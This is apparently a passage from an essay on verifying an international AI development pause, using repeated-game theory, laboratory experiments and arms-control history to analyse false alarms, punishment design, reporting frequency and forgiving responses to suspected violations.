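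In *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Dvorak and Fehrler (2018) let some players chat. Without chat, it made no difference whether signals were perfect, public or private. When partners could chat only before the first round, cooperation began high, but over 11 rounds it fell by 35 percentage points with private signals and 31 with public ones. When they could chat before every round, it fell by less than 1 point with private signals and by 8 with public ones. The contrast was smaller among experienced players. In the last three games, cooperation with private signals fell by 36 points when partners could chat only before the first round and by 12 when they could chat before every round. Many players used the chat to report their private signals truthfully.

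The experiment gives stronger evidence that regular consultation works than it does for any theory of why, because players also used the chat to coordinate their choices, which would have helped whatever they said about signals. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) looked more closely at mismatched signals, using public signals whose correlation depended on both players' actions. Players used the correlation but did not cooperate more as a result.

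### Evidence that is costly to reveal

A government that shows how it discovered a hidden training run may reveal an intercepted cable or the identity of a spy, a risk that a student reporting a signal in a laboratory does not face. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this kind of problem the disclosure dilemma. As Coe and Vaynman summarize it, revealing that a state has cheated can weaken other states' reasons to comply or damage the revealing state's ability to detect future cheating.

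The running payoffs illustrate the second danger. Suppose that satellites give Washington a 20 percent chance of detecting a breakout in time, and that an engineer inside a Chinese laboratory raises this to 50 percent. The agreement holds because 50 percent is above the 32 percent threshold. If Washington uses the engineer's evidence to protest against a minor violation and loses the engineer as a source, its chance of detection drops back to 20 percent, and a breakout becomes worth attempting. Washington may therefore decide to say nothing, but if Beijing expects this, it can commit minor violations freely.

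Exchanging reports in every round, as proposed by Compte and by Kandori and Matsushima, would make the difficulty worse. A state would have to report even when it had seen nothing, so a rival with a secret program would learn that nobody had noticed it. Under SALT I, the superpowers instead set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where each could privately question the other about something suspicious and choose which evidence to bring, without having to make regular reports.

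Spying also carries risks. A spy with enough access to check whether a laboratory is training a forbidden model may be able to steal a permitted one. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spies tend to shrink the leader's advantage in a technological race, which leaves the leader less room to spend on safety, and that they tend to increase hostility between the competitors. So a state that refuses inspectors still faces part of the transparency-security trade-off if its rival uses more spies instead.

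### Turning private evidence into a public finding

A joint secretariat could receive evidence from both governments in confidence and publish only its conclusions. Both governments would then see the same finding at the same time and could respond to it as they would to any other public signal. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, analyze a similar arrangement for companies that have promised to tell one another about cyberattacks but would rather hide their own. Patient companies can cooperate if a body publishes ratings of each company's honesty, even imperfect ones. Without such a body, they can still cooperate by exchanging their private assessments, as in Kandori and Matsushima's theory.

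Nuclear inspectors already rely partly on states' intelligence. According to Baker, they look for undeclared facilities by combining their own limited information with voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, which have the spies and satellites. For sensitive tests of AI monitoring systems, Daley proposes a panel of cleared or jointly trusted experts who would protect the methods but release their conclusions and the range of uncertainty. A secretariat could handle intelligence the same way. Daley warns that such a panel cannot give the parties shared assurance if they distrust it or how it handles their information.

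Voluntary tips are also selective. An agency will share only what it can safely reveal and what suits its government, so the secretariat may report no violation only because nobody chose to share evidence of one. A government with convincing private evidence that a breakout was weeks from success would also be unlikely to wait for a public finding, even though neither state has a reason to act on private intelligence as long as both respond only to public findings.

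To publish a finding that both sides believe, the secretariat would usually have to confirm a tip itself, which requires some access, but much less than an inspectorate would need without tips. In the earlier example of 100 declared sites, inspectors choosing at random had to visit 32 to deter a violation at one of them. If intelligence could narrow the search to 20 sites, with an 80 percent chance that the site with the violation was among them, eight visits would be enough.

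## What false alarms cost

Neither Coe and Vaynman's model nor Gan's includes false alarms. Without them, if the threat of a race deters both states, neither has to carry it out, and the only losses are the expense of monitoring and any secrets it exposes. If alarms can be wrong, states will sometimes carry out the threat even though both kept the agreement, and each mistake loses part of the agreement's value.

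### Price wars that nobody started

Green and Porter (1984) worked out the consequences for price-fixing cartels in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. In their model, firms hold down output to keep the price high. Each firm knows its own output and the market price, but not what the others produce. The price also moves with demand, which no firm observes directly, so a low price may mean that a firm overproduced or only that customers bought less.

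The firms agree on a trigger price. While the market price stays above it, each firm produces its restricted share. When the price falls below it, they all expand to the output they would choose without a cartel, stay there for a fixed number of periods, and then return to restraint. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes such a price war more likely. The agreement holds if the extra profit from producing slightly more is exactly offset by the expected loss from making a price war more likely.

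In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats. Each can work out that the others are complying, so when the price drops, they all know that weak demand is the reason. They start the price war anyway, because if they ignored price drops that they knew came from weak demand, overproducing would carry no risk and every firm would do it. Once the war has begun, no firm gains by being the only one to restrict output, just as Washington would gain nothing by ignoring a public report that it believed to be mistaken.

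Green and Porter think that American rail freight in the 1880s fits the model well. They describe a hypothetical cartel with parameters close to those Porter had estimated for the railroads. A price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks, so the firms spend a fifth of their time fighting. In the model these price wars sustain the cartel, though economists had usually taken them as a sign that a cartel was breaking down. The railroad data fit this account but don't prove it, because real cheating would also produce recurring price wars.

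The model also assumes that the industry is stable over time, so that firms know how often the price falls by chance. Governments starting an AI pause would have no record from which to estimate how often false alarms occur.

### The price of punishing together

Let q be the probability of an alarm in a period when one state cheats, p the probability when both comply, and L = q/p the likelihood ratio. After an alarm, both states race for a while, and each loses D in discounted future payoffs as a result.

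A state that cheats gains T − C now and raises the chance of an alarm by q − p. To deter it, the punishment must satisfy

(q − p)D ≥ T − C,

so the mildest punishment that works is D = (T − C)/(q − p). Two honest states still suffer it with probability p in every period, which costs each of them pD on average. The best average payoff is therefore

C − p(T − C)/(q − p) = C − (T − C)/(L − 1).

*Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2007) derives the same expression for one long-lived player facing a succession of short-lived ones. *Lectures 5–6* (Wolitzky, 2024) derives it for two partners and shows that they can't do better as long as both always take the same action. The table applies the expression to the running payoffs, with a detection probability of 35 percent per period.

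| False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Loss each alarm must impose (D) | Average payoff | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.0 | 2.33 | 2.38 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 1.75 | 4.67 | 1.57 | 0.89 |
| 25% | 1.4 | 7.00 | 0.75 | None is high enough |

All three rows have detection rates above the 32 percent that was enough without false alarms. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate and a discount factor of 0.9, two periods of racing after each alarm will deter cheating. At 20 percent, the race has to last 24 periods and a false alarm occurs every five periods on average, so the agreement is in force only about a sixth of the time. At 25 percent, the formula gives less than the 1.0 that each state would get from an open race, so no joint punishment can sustain the agreement. The likelihood ratio has to exceed (T − R)/(C − R), or 1.47, which with 35 percent detection means a false-alarm rate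 below 24 percent.

Patience does not reduce the loss, because the discount factor does not appear in the formula. More patient states can race less often after an alarm, but each race matters more to them, and the two effects cancel out. Under grim trigger, where both states race forever after the first alarm, more patient states do worse. With 5 percent false alarms, they average 2.03 at a discount factor of 0.9 and only 1.25 at 0.99, which is an argument for more forgiving responses.

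Only the ratio of q to p affects the average payoff, so reducing false alarms can raise it as much as improving detection. Starting from 35 percent detection and 20 percent false alarms, either doubling the detection rate or halving the false alarm rate raises the average payoff from 1.57 to 2.22. Doubling detection requires less patience from the two governments, with a discount factor of 0.53 instead of 0.70. But a system that catches 90 percent of violations and accuses honest states 45 percent of the time gives an average payoff of only 1.80, while one that catches 20 percent and accuses honest states 1 percent of the time gives 2.46.

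A looser agreement can also help. Green and Porter note that the best cartel restricts output less than a monopolist would, because giving up some profit in normal times makes price wars rarer and shorter. If a higher cap on AI development lowered C from 2.5 to 2.3 but cut the gain from cheating from 0.7 to 0.3, the average payoff would rise from 1.57 to 1.90 with a likelihood ratio of 1.75.

### How sure to be before raising an alarm

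Analysts can choose how much evidence to demand. Suppose cheating raises some measurement, such as a region's power use, by one standard deviation of its normal fluctuation. The table shows what happens as analysts demand more extreme readings.

| Reading that triggers an alarm | False-alarm rate | Detection probability | Average payoff | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation above normal | 16% | 50% | 2.17 | 0.64 |
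| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 16% | 2.38 | 0.79 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 2.3% | 2.46 | 0.96 |

Very patient states do best with the strictest standard for raising an alarm, even though it detects only 2.3 percent of violations in any one period. Alarms are rare, but their consequences are so severe that the small added risk of triggering one is enough to deter violations. This works only if a missed violation brings a temporary gain, and fails if one missed breakout decides the contest.

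False alarms also raise the required detection probability in the pessimists' hardest version, in which a secret advance either sets off an alarm at once, followed by a permanent race, or wins for good. Without false alarms, a detection probability of 32 percent is enough. If honest states also set off an alarm in 5 percent of periods, again leading to a permanent race, the requirement rises to 55 percent at a discount factor of 0.9. With 20 percent false alarms, it is 81 percent. The requirement rises because a government that expects a mistake to end the agreement fairly soon has less to lose by breaking it first.

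### Making the accused state pay

Green and Porter's firms punish everyone because a low price is equally strong evidence against each of them. By contrast, the central condition in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) is that cheating by one player must produce a different pattern of public signals from cheating by another. Sufficiently patient players can then come as close as they like to full cooperation, even with noisy monitoring, because a punishment can transfer value to the other player instead of destroying it.

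Wolitzky illustrates this with two partners who can pay each other money. With the payoffs from the running example, suppose a secretariat reports on each state separately, with a 35 percent chance of detecting cheating and a 20 percent chance of a false alarm, and any state it accuses must pay the other a fine. Cheating raises the chance of paying by 15 percentage points, so a fine of 0.7/0.15, or 4.67, deters it. An honest state pays the fine one period in five, or 0.93 a period on average, but receives the same average amount from its honest rival. Each therefore averages the full 2.5, compared with 1.57 under joint punishment. With 25 percent false alarms, where joint punishment fails altogether, the fine rises to 7.0 and the average payoff is still 2.5.

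The states must also be willing to pay. If refusing to pay leads to a permanent race, the future of the agreement is worth 13.5 to each state at a discount factor of 0.9, so they will pay either fine. But the necessary fine grows as the reports become less informative. If cheating raised the chance of an alarm by less than about 5 percentage points, the fine would exceed 13.5, and an accused state would rather leave the agreement than pay.

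A single alarm that doesn't identify the cheater can't support such payments. If Washington had to compensate Beijing after every alarm, Washington would have more reason to comply, but Beijing would have a reason to cheat because its own cheating would bring in money. When two states each choose whether to comply or cheat, the monitoring needs at least three possible results, such as no alarm, an alarm about Washington and an alarm about Beijing.

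If states won't pay each other in money, the accused state could instead hold back for a period while its rival advances. In the running example, the accused state loses 1.9 and its rival gains 0.7, a net loss of 1.2. In a period of open racing, each state loses 1.5. For the same deterrent effect, one-sided restraint wastes less than a third as much as open racing. Very patient states can avoid nearly all of the waste by keeping a running account, in which a false alarm about one state cancels a false alarm about the other and they only have to settle a lasting imbalance.

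### Does AI monitoring show who cheated?

Much of the monitoring evidence would clearly concern one country. An inspector's report on a data center in Texas is about the United States, and an unexplained load on a power grid in Inner Mongolia is about China. Some signals would be harder to attribute. A shipment of chips might disappear in a third country, or someone might anonymously publish a model that no permitted training run could have produced. Even when the location is clear, a company may have broken the limit without its government's knowledge, though fining the government would at least give it a reason to supervise the company.

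The larger gap is in the punishments. In Gan's model, and in Aarne and Petrie's in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, both states know who cheated, but the response is still a race that raises the risk of catastrophe for both. To penalize only the cheater, a treaty would need something it could transfer to the other state. The two governments could put money in escrow or adjust each side's quota of permitted computing power. The lopsided period of restraint looks much less suitable, because a state that lets its rival advance alone may never catch up.

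Governments that comply with the agreement would find such fines hard to defend at home. At a 20 percent false-alarm rate, the fine is about three times what a state gains from the agreement each period, and a compliant state would owe it one period in five on average. At a 5 percent rate, the fine would be half as large, and the state would owe it one period in twenty.

Compensation also gives each state a motive to frame the other. Under joint punishment nobody profits from a false alarm, but a state that expected to collect 4.67 from one might plant evidence or bribe a witness. Fudenberg and colleagues' theorem could cover this only if framing were counted as another kind of cheating and the public signals revealed it too.

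The theorem also describes what happens as players become almost perfectly patient. Fudenberg and Levine point out that it requires the signals to differ according to who cheated, but not by any particular amount. For governments with a limited horizon, the size of that difference matters a great deal.

### When faster reporting makes things worse

A secretariat can make cooperation harder by reporting more often. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) compares three changes: a lower interest rate, which makes players more patient; a shorter period before players can change their actions; and a shorter delay before they learn the accumulated results. With perfect monitoring, the three are equivalent. With imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate always makes cooperation easier, but the other two changes always make it harder when the rate is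 already low.

A small example shows why delaying reports can help. Suppose the secretariat's monthly report detects cheating 35 percent of the time and gives a false alarm in 20 percent of honest months, so that states which respond to each report have an average payoff of 1.57. Now suppose the secretariat releases its reports two at a time, and the states race only if both are alarms. Honest states set off both alarms 4 percent of the time. A state that cheats in one of the months raises this to 7 percent, so the punishment must lower a state's payoff by 0.7/0.03, or 23.3. Honest states then lose 0.04 × 23.3, or 0.93, the same amount as before. But they lose it every two months instead of every month, because one threat now deters cheating in both. Their average payoff rises to about 2.03.

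The scheme would collapse if the secretariat published January's report in January. A state that saw a clean report would know that nothing it did in February could trigger a race in March, so it would cheat. The scheme also needs much harsher punishment and therefore more patience, with a monthly discount factor of about 0.96. Waiting also uses up part of the response window, so the scheme suits only violations that take far longer than two months to become decisive.

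### Alarms and confirmations

The effect of frequent reporting also depends on whether the reports contain bad news or good news. Cheating makes bad news, such as the discovery of undeclared chips, more common. Good news is more common under compliance, as when an inspector happens to confirm that a cluster is doing what its owner declared.

Suppose one monitoring system produces alarms at random, on average 0.05 times a month if both states comply and 0.35 times if one cheats. A second system produces confirmations at random, on average three times a month if both states comply and once if one cheats. The states race after any period with an alarm in the first system, and after any period without a confirmation in the second. In both systems, they race for just long enough to deter cheating.

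| How often states review and respond | Average payoff with alarms | Average payoff with confirmations |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 2.36 | 2.39 |
| Weekly | 2.38 | 1.42 |
| Daily | 2.38 | 1.00 (open race) |

A month without a confirmation is strong evidence of cheating, because an honest pair would go that long without one only 5 percent of the time. But a single day without one is almost no evidence, since honest states get none on nine days out of ten. If the states review confirmations more often than about every six days, they can't cooperate at all. An alarm, by contrast, is equally good evidence whether it is reported daily or monthly. Monthly review still has an advantage, not shown in the table, because states can wait for two alarms in the same month before they race, which raises the average payoff to 2.48.

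Many of the signals in an AI agreement would be continuous readings, such as power use, heat or network traffic, rather than sudden alarms or confirmations. If cheating shifts a monthly average by two standard deviations, a test with 5 percent false alarms detects it 64 percent of the time. The same test detects a day of cheating from the daily average 10 percent of the time, and an hour of cheating from the hourly average 5.8 percent of the time, barely above its false alarm rate. A stricter test would improve the likelihood ratio, but it would catch cheating so rarely that the punishment would have to be worse than a permanent race. Wolitzky shows that with this kind of noise, joint punishment eventually fails as the periods get shorter. To make up for it, patience would have to grow almost exponentially faster than the noise. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and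 Wolitzky, 2023) gives a general limit on how strong incentives can be for a given combination of patience and monitoring precision.

The harm comes from judging data in small pieces, not from collecting it, so a secretariat could record power use every second and still assess it once a quarter. But finding a hidden cluster is already strong evidence of cheating, so there is little to gain by waiting.

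Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2010), in *The Role of Information in Repeated Games With Frequent Actions*, find that when players act frequently, continuous noisy signals can support transfers between them but not punishments that destroy value. Sudden signals can support both. An agreement that responds quickly and relies heavily on power readings, which are continuous and noisy, therefore has to make the accused state compensate the other.

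Fudenberg and Levine find another exception. Frequent monitoring works well for patient players if cheating makes a signal more erratic, rather than only shifting its average, because extreme readings in either direction are then strong evidence of cheating. A forbidden training run that made a region's power use swing sharply would be easier to police than one that only raised it.

Monitors can also turn weak confirmations into useful alarms by setting a deadline. When confirmations arrive at random, a missing one is only weak evidence of cheating, but an honest operator can nearly always produce a record it has agreed to keep. If honest operators met a demand for records 99 percent of the time and cheats met it 65 percent of the time, a missed deadline would have a likelihood ratio of 35, and the average payoff would be 2.48. Random challenges to a data center's hashed traffic would work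 this way if honest operators rarely lose their data.

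## How to respond to a suspected violation

A treaty can fix in advance how long both states will race after an alarm. The government that receives the alarm will still want to know whether its rival has cheated, and a single alarm may be weaker evidence of cheating than it seems.

### What one alarm proves

Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival is running a secret program. The government's monitors would raise an alarm in 35 percent of months if the program existed and in 5 percent if it didn't. In 1,000 cases like this, 50 rivals would be cheating and 950 complying. In one month, the monitors would raise an average of 17.5 correct alarms and 47.5 false ones, so after one alarm the chance that the rival is cheating is 17.5 out of 65, or about 27 percent.

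A second alarm raises the probability of a violation to 72 percent, and a third raises it to 95 percent, if the alarms are independent. Two alarms from the same faulty power meter count as one. A month without alarms after the first one lowers the probability only to 20 percent, because the monitors miss most violations.

An official's initial suspicion matters as much as the alarm. One who first thought a violation 30 percent likely would now think it 75 percent likely, so two cabinet members who started with different suspicions could read the same report and reasonably disagree about whether to act.

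### How tit-for-tat repeats a mistake

The simplest response is tit-for-tat, which means complying at first and then copying the other side's last observed move. Suppose Washington receives a false alarm about Beijing in January, so it advances in February while Beijing complies. In March each copies what the other did in February, so Beijing advances and Washington complies. In April they swap again. One mistake has reduced each state's average payoff from 2.5 to 1.9, even though both followed the rule.

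The cycle continues until another mistake, which may restore cooperation or turn the alternation into an open race. Over a long enough period, the two states spend a quarter of their time in mutual restraint, a quarter racing and half taking turns to advance. Their average payoff is (2.5 + 3.2 + 0.6 + 1.0)/4, or 1.825. Better monitoring postpones the first mistake, but unless it eliminates mistakes, it doesn't change this long-run average, because the mistakes that end a cycle also become rarer.

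Tit-for-tat owes its reputation to two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the 63 surviving programs from the second tournament running again and replayed it 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 percent of the replays. But when they reversed 1 percent of moves at random, cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent and tit-for-tat lost its lead.

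One of the programs that overtook it, written by Otto Borufsen, usually copies its opponent but can break out of alternating retaliation. Every 25 moves it also checks the opponent's record and stops cooperating if it is bad enough. Knight and colleagues point out that testing the programs with errors is a little unfair, since many entrants would have prepared for errors if the rules had included them.

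### How much forgiveness is safe

Under generous tit-for-tat, a state forgives each violation with probability g and retaliates otherwise. This soon ends a cycle of retaliation, but if g is too high, cheating becomes worthwhile.

A rival that cheats once and then complies gains T − C. With probability 1 − g it suffers one period of retaliation, which costs it C − S. A rival that cheats all the time gets T whenever the other state forgives and R otherwise. For very patient states with nearly perfect monitoring, neither kind of cheating pays as long as g is no higher than the smaller of

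1 − (T − C)/(C − S) and (C − R)/(T − R).

Per Molander published this limit in 1985, and Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund later made it well known. With the payoffs from the running example, the first expression is 63 percent and the second, which is one minus the detection threshold, is 68 percent. A state can safely forgive violations up to the smaller of the two, 63 percent.

If each side's reports are wrong 5 percent of the time, the limit falls to 59 percent. Two states that forgive half of all alarms then average 2.44, compared with 1.825 under strict tit-for-tat. Forgiving even one alarm in ten would raise their average to 2.20.

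Weak monitoring leaves no margin for forgiveness. If monitors detect 35 percent of violations and give false alarms 5 percent of the time, cheating raises the chance of retaliation by only 30 percentage points, even if the other side retaliates after every alarm. With one period of retaliation, the cheat loses 0.57 on average but gains 0.7, so retaliation has to last longer to deter cheating.

Another remedy is contrition, in which a state that broke the rules by accident accepts one round of retaliation without answering it, and both states then return to restraint. This works when a laboratory has miscounted its computation and knows it. It doesn't help after a false alarm, because the accused state knows it did nothing wrong and sees the retaliation as an attack. If the alarm were public, the treaty could address this by requiring the accused state to accept the penalty whether or not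 it believed it had broken the rules.

States can also agree on a race of fixed length, like the cartels' price wars. Both know when it will end, so neither has to guess whether the other's latest move is a fresh violation. The shortest such race comes from a rule called Pavlov, under which a state complies if both states made the same choice in the previous period and advances otherwise. One mistake then leads to a single period of mutual racing. With accurate signals and the running payoffs, this deters cheating at any discount factor above 0.47. But a state following Pavlov complies every other period against a state that always advances.

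*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared these approaches using tournaments, simulated evolution and theory. Generosity did very well against players that had not adapted to errors, but contrition did even better against players that had adapted, restoring cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation. Pavlov was not robust.

The replayed tournament offers less support for generosity. Its winner under noise cooperated 61 percent of the time, slightly less than the average entrant, while tit-for-tat cooperated 70 percent of the time. However, programs in a tournament can gain by exploiting weak opponents, and many of these opponents had no defense against errors. Two governments in a restraint agreement face only each other, so neither can make up for a ruined agreement by beating other opponents.

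### What people do when moves go wrong

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each player's intended move with probability 1/8. Players knew when this had happened to their own move, but they couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

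The benefits of cooperation varied between treatments. Where they were too small to support a cooperative equilibrium, players cooperated 32 percent of the time, compared with 49 to 61 percent in the other main treatments. In the most favorable treatment, the researchers also varied the error rate.

| Chance that the computer reversed a move | Cooperation over all rounds | Cooperated after a partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after retaliating |
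|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Errors made people more patient with each other. Many said they had let the first defection pass because they assumed it was a mistake. A common strategy was tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. The researchers calculated that it would earn 29.7 points per game given how everybody else played in the most favorable treatment with the high error rate, compared with 29.0 for strict tit-for-tat, 24.0 for grim trigger and 21.0 for constant defection. About a quarter of the players nevertheless seem to have defected constantly. According to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, another team successfully replicated the study in 2016.

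The favorable treatments are the relevant ones for AI agreements, because the running payoffs fall between the two best treatments in the gain from cooperating relative to the temptation to defect. But Fudenberg and colleagues also found that tit-for-two-tats was never an equilibrium, because a player can exploit it by defecting every other round. With the running payoffs and perfect monitoring, a state that did this would average 2.85, while a rival playing tit-for-two-tats would average 1.55.

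Hardly any players tried this. A strategy that defected first and then played tit-for-two-tats would have earned 0.2 percent more than the best strategy in use, a gain that a student would be unlikely to notice in a 90-minute session. A government with a staff of analysts might notice it, especially if the treaty announced that first offenses would go unpunished. A random rule such as generous tit-for-tat is safer because nobody can be sure which offenses will go unpunished.

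People behaved differently when the signal couldn't show who had defected. In *Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy*, Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) gave both partners the same noisy signal about their joint conduct. A simple rule that compared the latest signal with a fixed threshold best described their play. Payoffs fell as the noise increased, but less than the theory predicted. Players earned less than the theoretical maximum when there was little noise and more than it when there was a lot. So some of these students kept cooperating when, according to the theory, they had no selfish reason to, but a treaty shouldn't rely on that.

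### Letting the evidence build up

Waiting can help distinguish an accident from a policy. *Accident or intention* describes a program that builds a model of its opponent's behavior. When a move doesn't fit the model, the program waits to see whether the change persists before treating it as deliberate. In the noisy category of a 2005 competition, the program's best version came third out of 165, behind two programs that had teams of accomplices feeding them points.

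*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a statistical rule with a guaranteed limit on mistaken punishment. The paper compares the rule to the anti-doping system that tracks an athlete's blood values over time and bans the athlete once the record makes clean behavior sufficiently unlikely. In the first version of the rule, players keep a running score of the evidence against each opponent and retaliate when it passes a threshold. With a threshold of 100, an honest player has at most a 1 percent chance of being punished by mistake, however long the game lasts. By contrast, under a treaty that responds to every alarm and has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, an honest state would have a 95 percent chance of being punished at least once in five years.

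A simplified version shows how much this protection delays retaliation. At the usual detection and false-alarm rates of 35 and 5 percent, each alarm multiplies the score by 7 and each quiet month multiplies it by 0.68. Three alarms in a row would take the score from 1 to 343 and trigger retaliation. But most months are quiet even when a state is cheating, so the score would take more than ten months on average to reach 100. Deterring a violation that lasts this long requires a monthly discount factor of about 0.9, and the wait would use up most of Gan's 12-month response window. Lowering the threshold to 20 would raise the lifetime risk of wrongful punishment to 5 percent and still mean waiting about seven months.

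A long clean record can also delay the detection of later cheating. After 12 quiet months the score would be about 0.01, and a state that then began a secret program would have roughly twice as long before the score reached 100 as one that cheated from the start. The guarantee of eventual detection in Capitaine and colleagues therefore covers only players who deviate in the same way throughout. Their second version tests each block of rounds separately, disregarding earlier blocks. It deters every kind of deviation but no longer limits the risk of wrongful punishment over the whole game. In both versions punishment is permanent, so there is leniency only before a player is found to have deviated.

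### Yellow rain and a radar in Siberia

In September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins as weapons in Southeast Asia. Refugees had described a yellow rain that made people ill, and an American laboratory had found toxins in a plant sample. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues later argued that the yellow spots were bee droppings, full of pollen. Other laboratories mostly failed to find the toxins, but the United States government never withdrew the charge.

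The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors who could settle the matter. Its formal remedy was a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union was running an enormous secret biological weapons program at the time, as Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The American suspicion was therefore correct even though the evidence for this particular accusation was probably wrong, which shows that clearing a state of one charge doesn't establish that it is complying.

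The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which allowed new early-warning radars only on the edges of each country, facing outward. The radar stood deep in Siberia, where American satellites spotted it in 1983. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space and let American congressmen visit in 1987. In 1989 it admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

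Many Americans had wanted to leave the treaty or refuse new ones until Moscow corrected the violation. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the treaty survived and that the two governments signed the 1987 agreement on intermediate-range missiles with the violation still unresolved. They argue that leaving a treaty is often a poor punishment, because the injured state also loses the restraint and information it still values. When the United States left the Open Skies Treaty over Russian violations, for example, it lost a source of information about Russian forces that it had used during the 2014 crisis in Ukraine.

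Six years passed between the discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar and the Soviet admission that it violated the ABM Treaty. Washington could safely wait because one unfinished radar was far less than a national missile defense. The whole pause in Plan A is shorter than six years.

### Steps between a question and a restart

Treaty designers have tried to add more options between ignoring a violation and leaving the treaty. One is a joint commission like the one under SALT I. Another, described by Egel and Vaynman, is the "snapback" clause in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The clause let the other parties restore sanctions without withdrawing, and Iran could have them lifted again by correcting the violation.

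A draft AI treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025 sets out escalating responses to a suspected violation. A party with a concern first asks the other for an explanation. It can also seek a challenge inspection, a visit to a site that it considers suspicious. If a state still appears to be building superintelligence, the draft allows "protective actions", which include sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. These are a last resort, and sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first except in emergencies.

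The inspection is the most valuable step. Suppose that after one alarm, the chance that the rival is cheating is 27 percent, and inspectors then visit the site. If they detect 90 percent of violations and wrongly report one at 5 percent of innocent sites, reporting a violation raises the chance of cheating to 87 percent, while reporting none lowers it to 4 percent.

Punishing only after both an alarm and an inspection that indicates cheating slightly lowers the monthly chance of catching a cheat, from 35 to 31.5 percent. But it reduces the chance of punishing an honest state from one month in 20 to one in 400. With joint punishment, this raises the average payoff from 2.38 to 2.49, not counting the cost of the inspections or any secrets they reveal.

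A state may refuse the visit for reasons unrelated to cheating, as Iraq often did. If 90 percent of cheating states and 30 percent of honest ones would refuse, a refusal after one alarm raises the chance of cheating only to about 52 percent. This could justify sanctions or a temporary cut in the state's computing quota, but it would hardly justify an AI race. States may also hesitate to request a visit. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, but no member requested one in its first 25 years. An AI treaty could make visits automatic after certain alarms, so that no state has to insult another by requesting one.

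A response that starts mildly still needs a severe last step, because a state that expects only questions and a small quota cut will accept them and cheat anyway. Scher and colleagues' last step is for the injured states to try to stop the forbidden program, whereas in Gan's game they restart their own. Stopping the program could prevent a race, but a threat to bomb data centers in a nuclear-armed country is harder to believe than a threat to restart one's own program.

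### When a mistake cannot be undone

All the forgiving rules depend on the players being able to recover their earlier position. In the Harvard experiment, a player who wrongly let a defection pass lost a few points and could retaliate in the next round, but a state that wrongly lets a breakout pass may have no chance to respond. The pessimists can fairly argue that we can learn little about a contest that one move could decide from tournaments with 150 moves per match.

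Even a short investigation can undermine deterrence. If one unanswered violation is enough to win the whole contest, deterrence requires a detection probability of at least 31.8 percent. Waiting for the inspectors to confirm each alarm lowers the detection probability from 35 percent to 31.5 percent, just below that minimum.

But restarting by mistake may also be irreversible. A state can stop a training run, but its researchers will remember what they learned, and its rival may have started a run of its own. Suppose that any race or successful breakout would be permanent, and that a state can either restart at once or wait for an inspection that will establish whether the rival is guilty. If the state restarts at once and the rival is innocent, it loses 1.5 per period. If it waits and a guilty rival completes its breakout before the inspection ends, it loses R − S per period. The table shows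 how large R − S must be for restarting at once to be the better choice.

| Evidence so far | 10% chance that a guilty rival finishes first | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm (27% likely to be cheating) | 41 | 8.1 |
| Two alarms (72%) | 5.8 | 1.2 |

In the running example the loss is only 0.4, so the state should wait in all four cases. If S were −50, the loss would be 51, and the state should restart at the first alarm, even though that alarm is probably false. If two governments both feared a breakout this much, a false alarm would set off the race immediately, and an honest state could expect one within two years.

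The time available for an investigation depends on the response window. In Gan's game, each month a state spends checking a finding leaves it one month less to respond. With a 12-month window, one month of checking raises the required monitoring from 0.032 to 0.035 findings a month, which the parties would still pay for. Checking could last about five months before the monitoring became too expensive. With a seven-month window, it could last about three days.

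A treaty could gain time by requiring the suspected data center to shut down until inspectors have finished. This would stop a guilty operator from making progress there. If the operator is innocent, the accusing state could compensate it for the business it lost. A shutdown requirement doesn't help if the alarm is a tip about a cluster that nobody has located.

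## Whether detection comes in time while computing power grows

The chance of exposing a secret program before it succeeds depends on how long the program takes. Inspectors who make 0.0319 findings a month, just enough to deter cheating in Gan's example, have a 17 percent chance of exposing it within six months, 32 percent within a year and 85 percent within five years. The same inspectors therefore deter less as breakouts get faster, which Gan shows happens during a pause if the states keep adding chips.

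### Warning time in nuclear arms control

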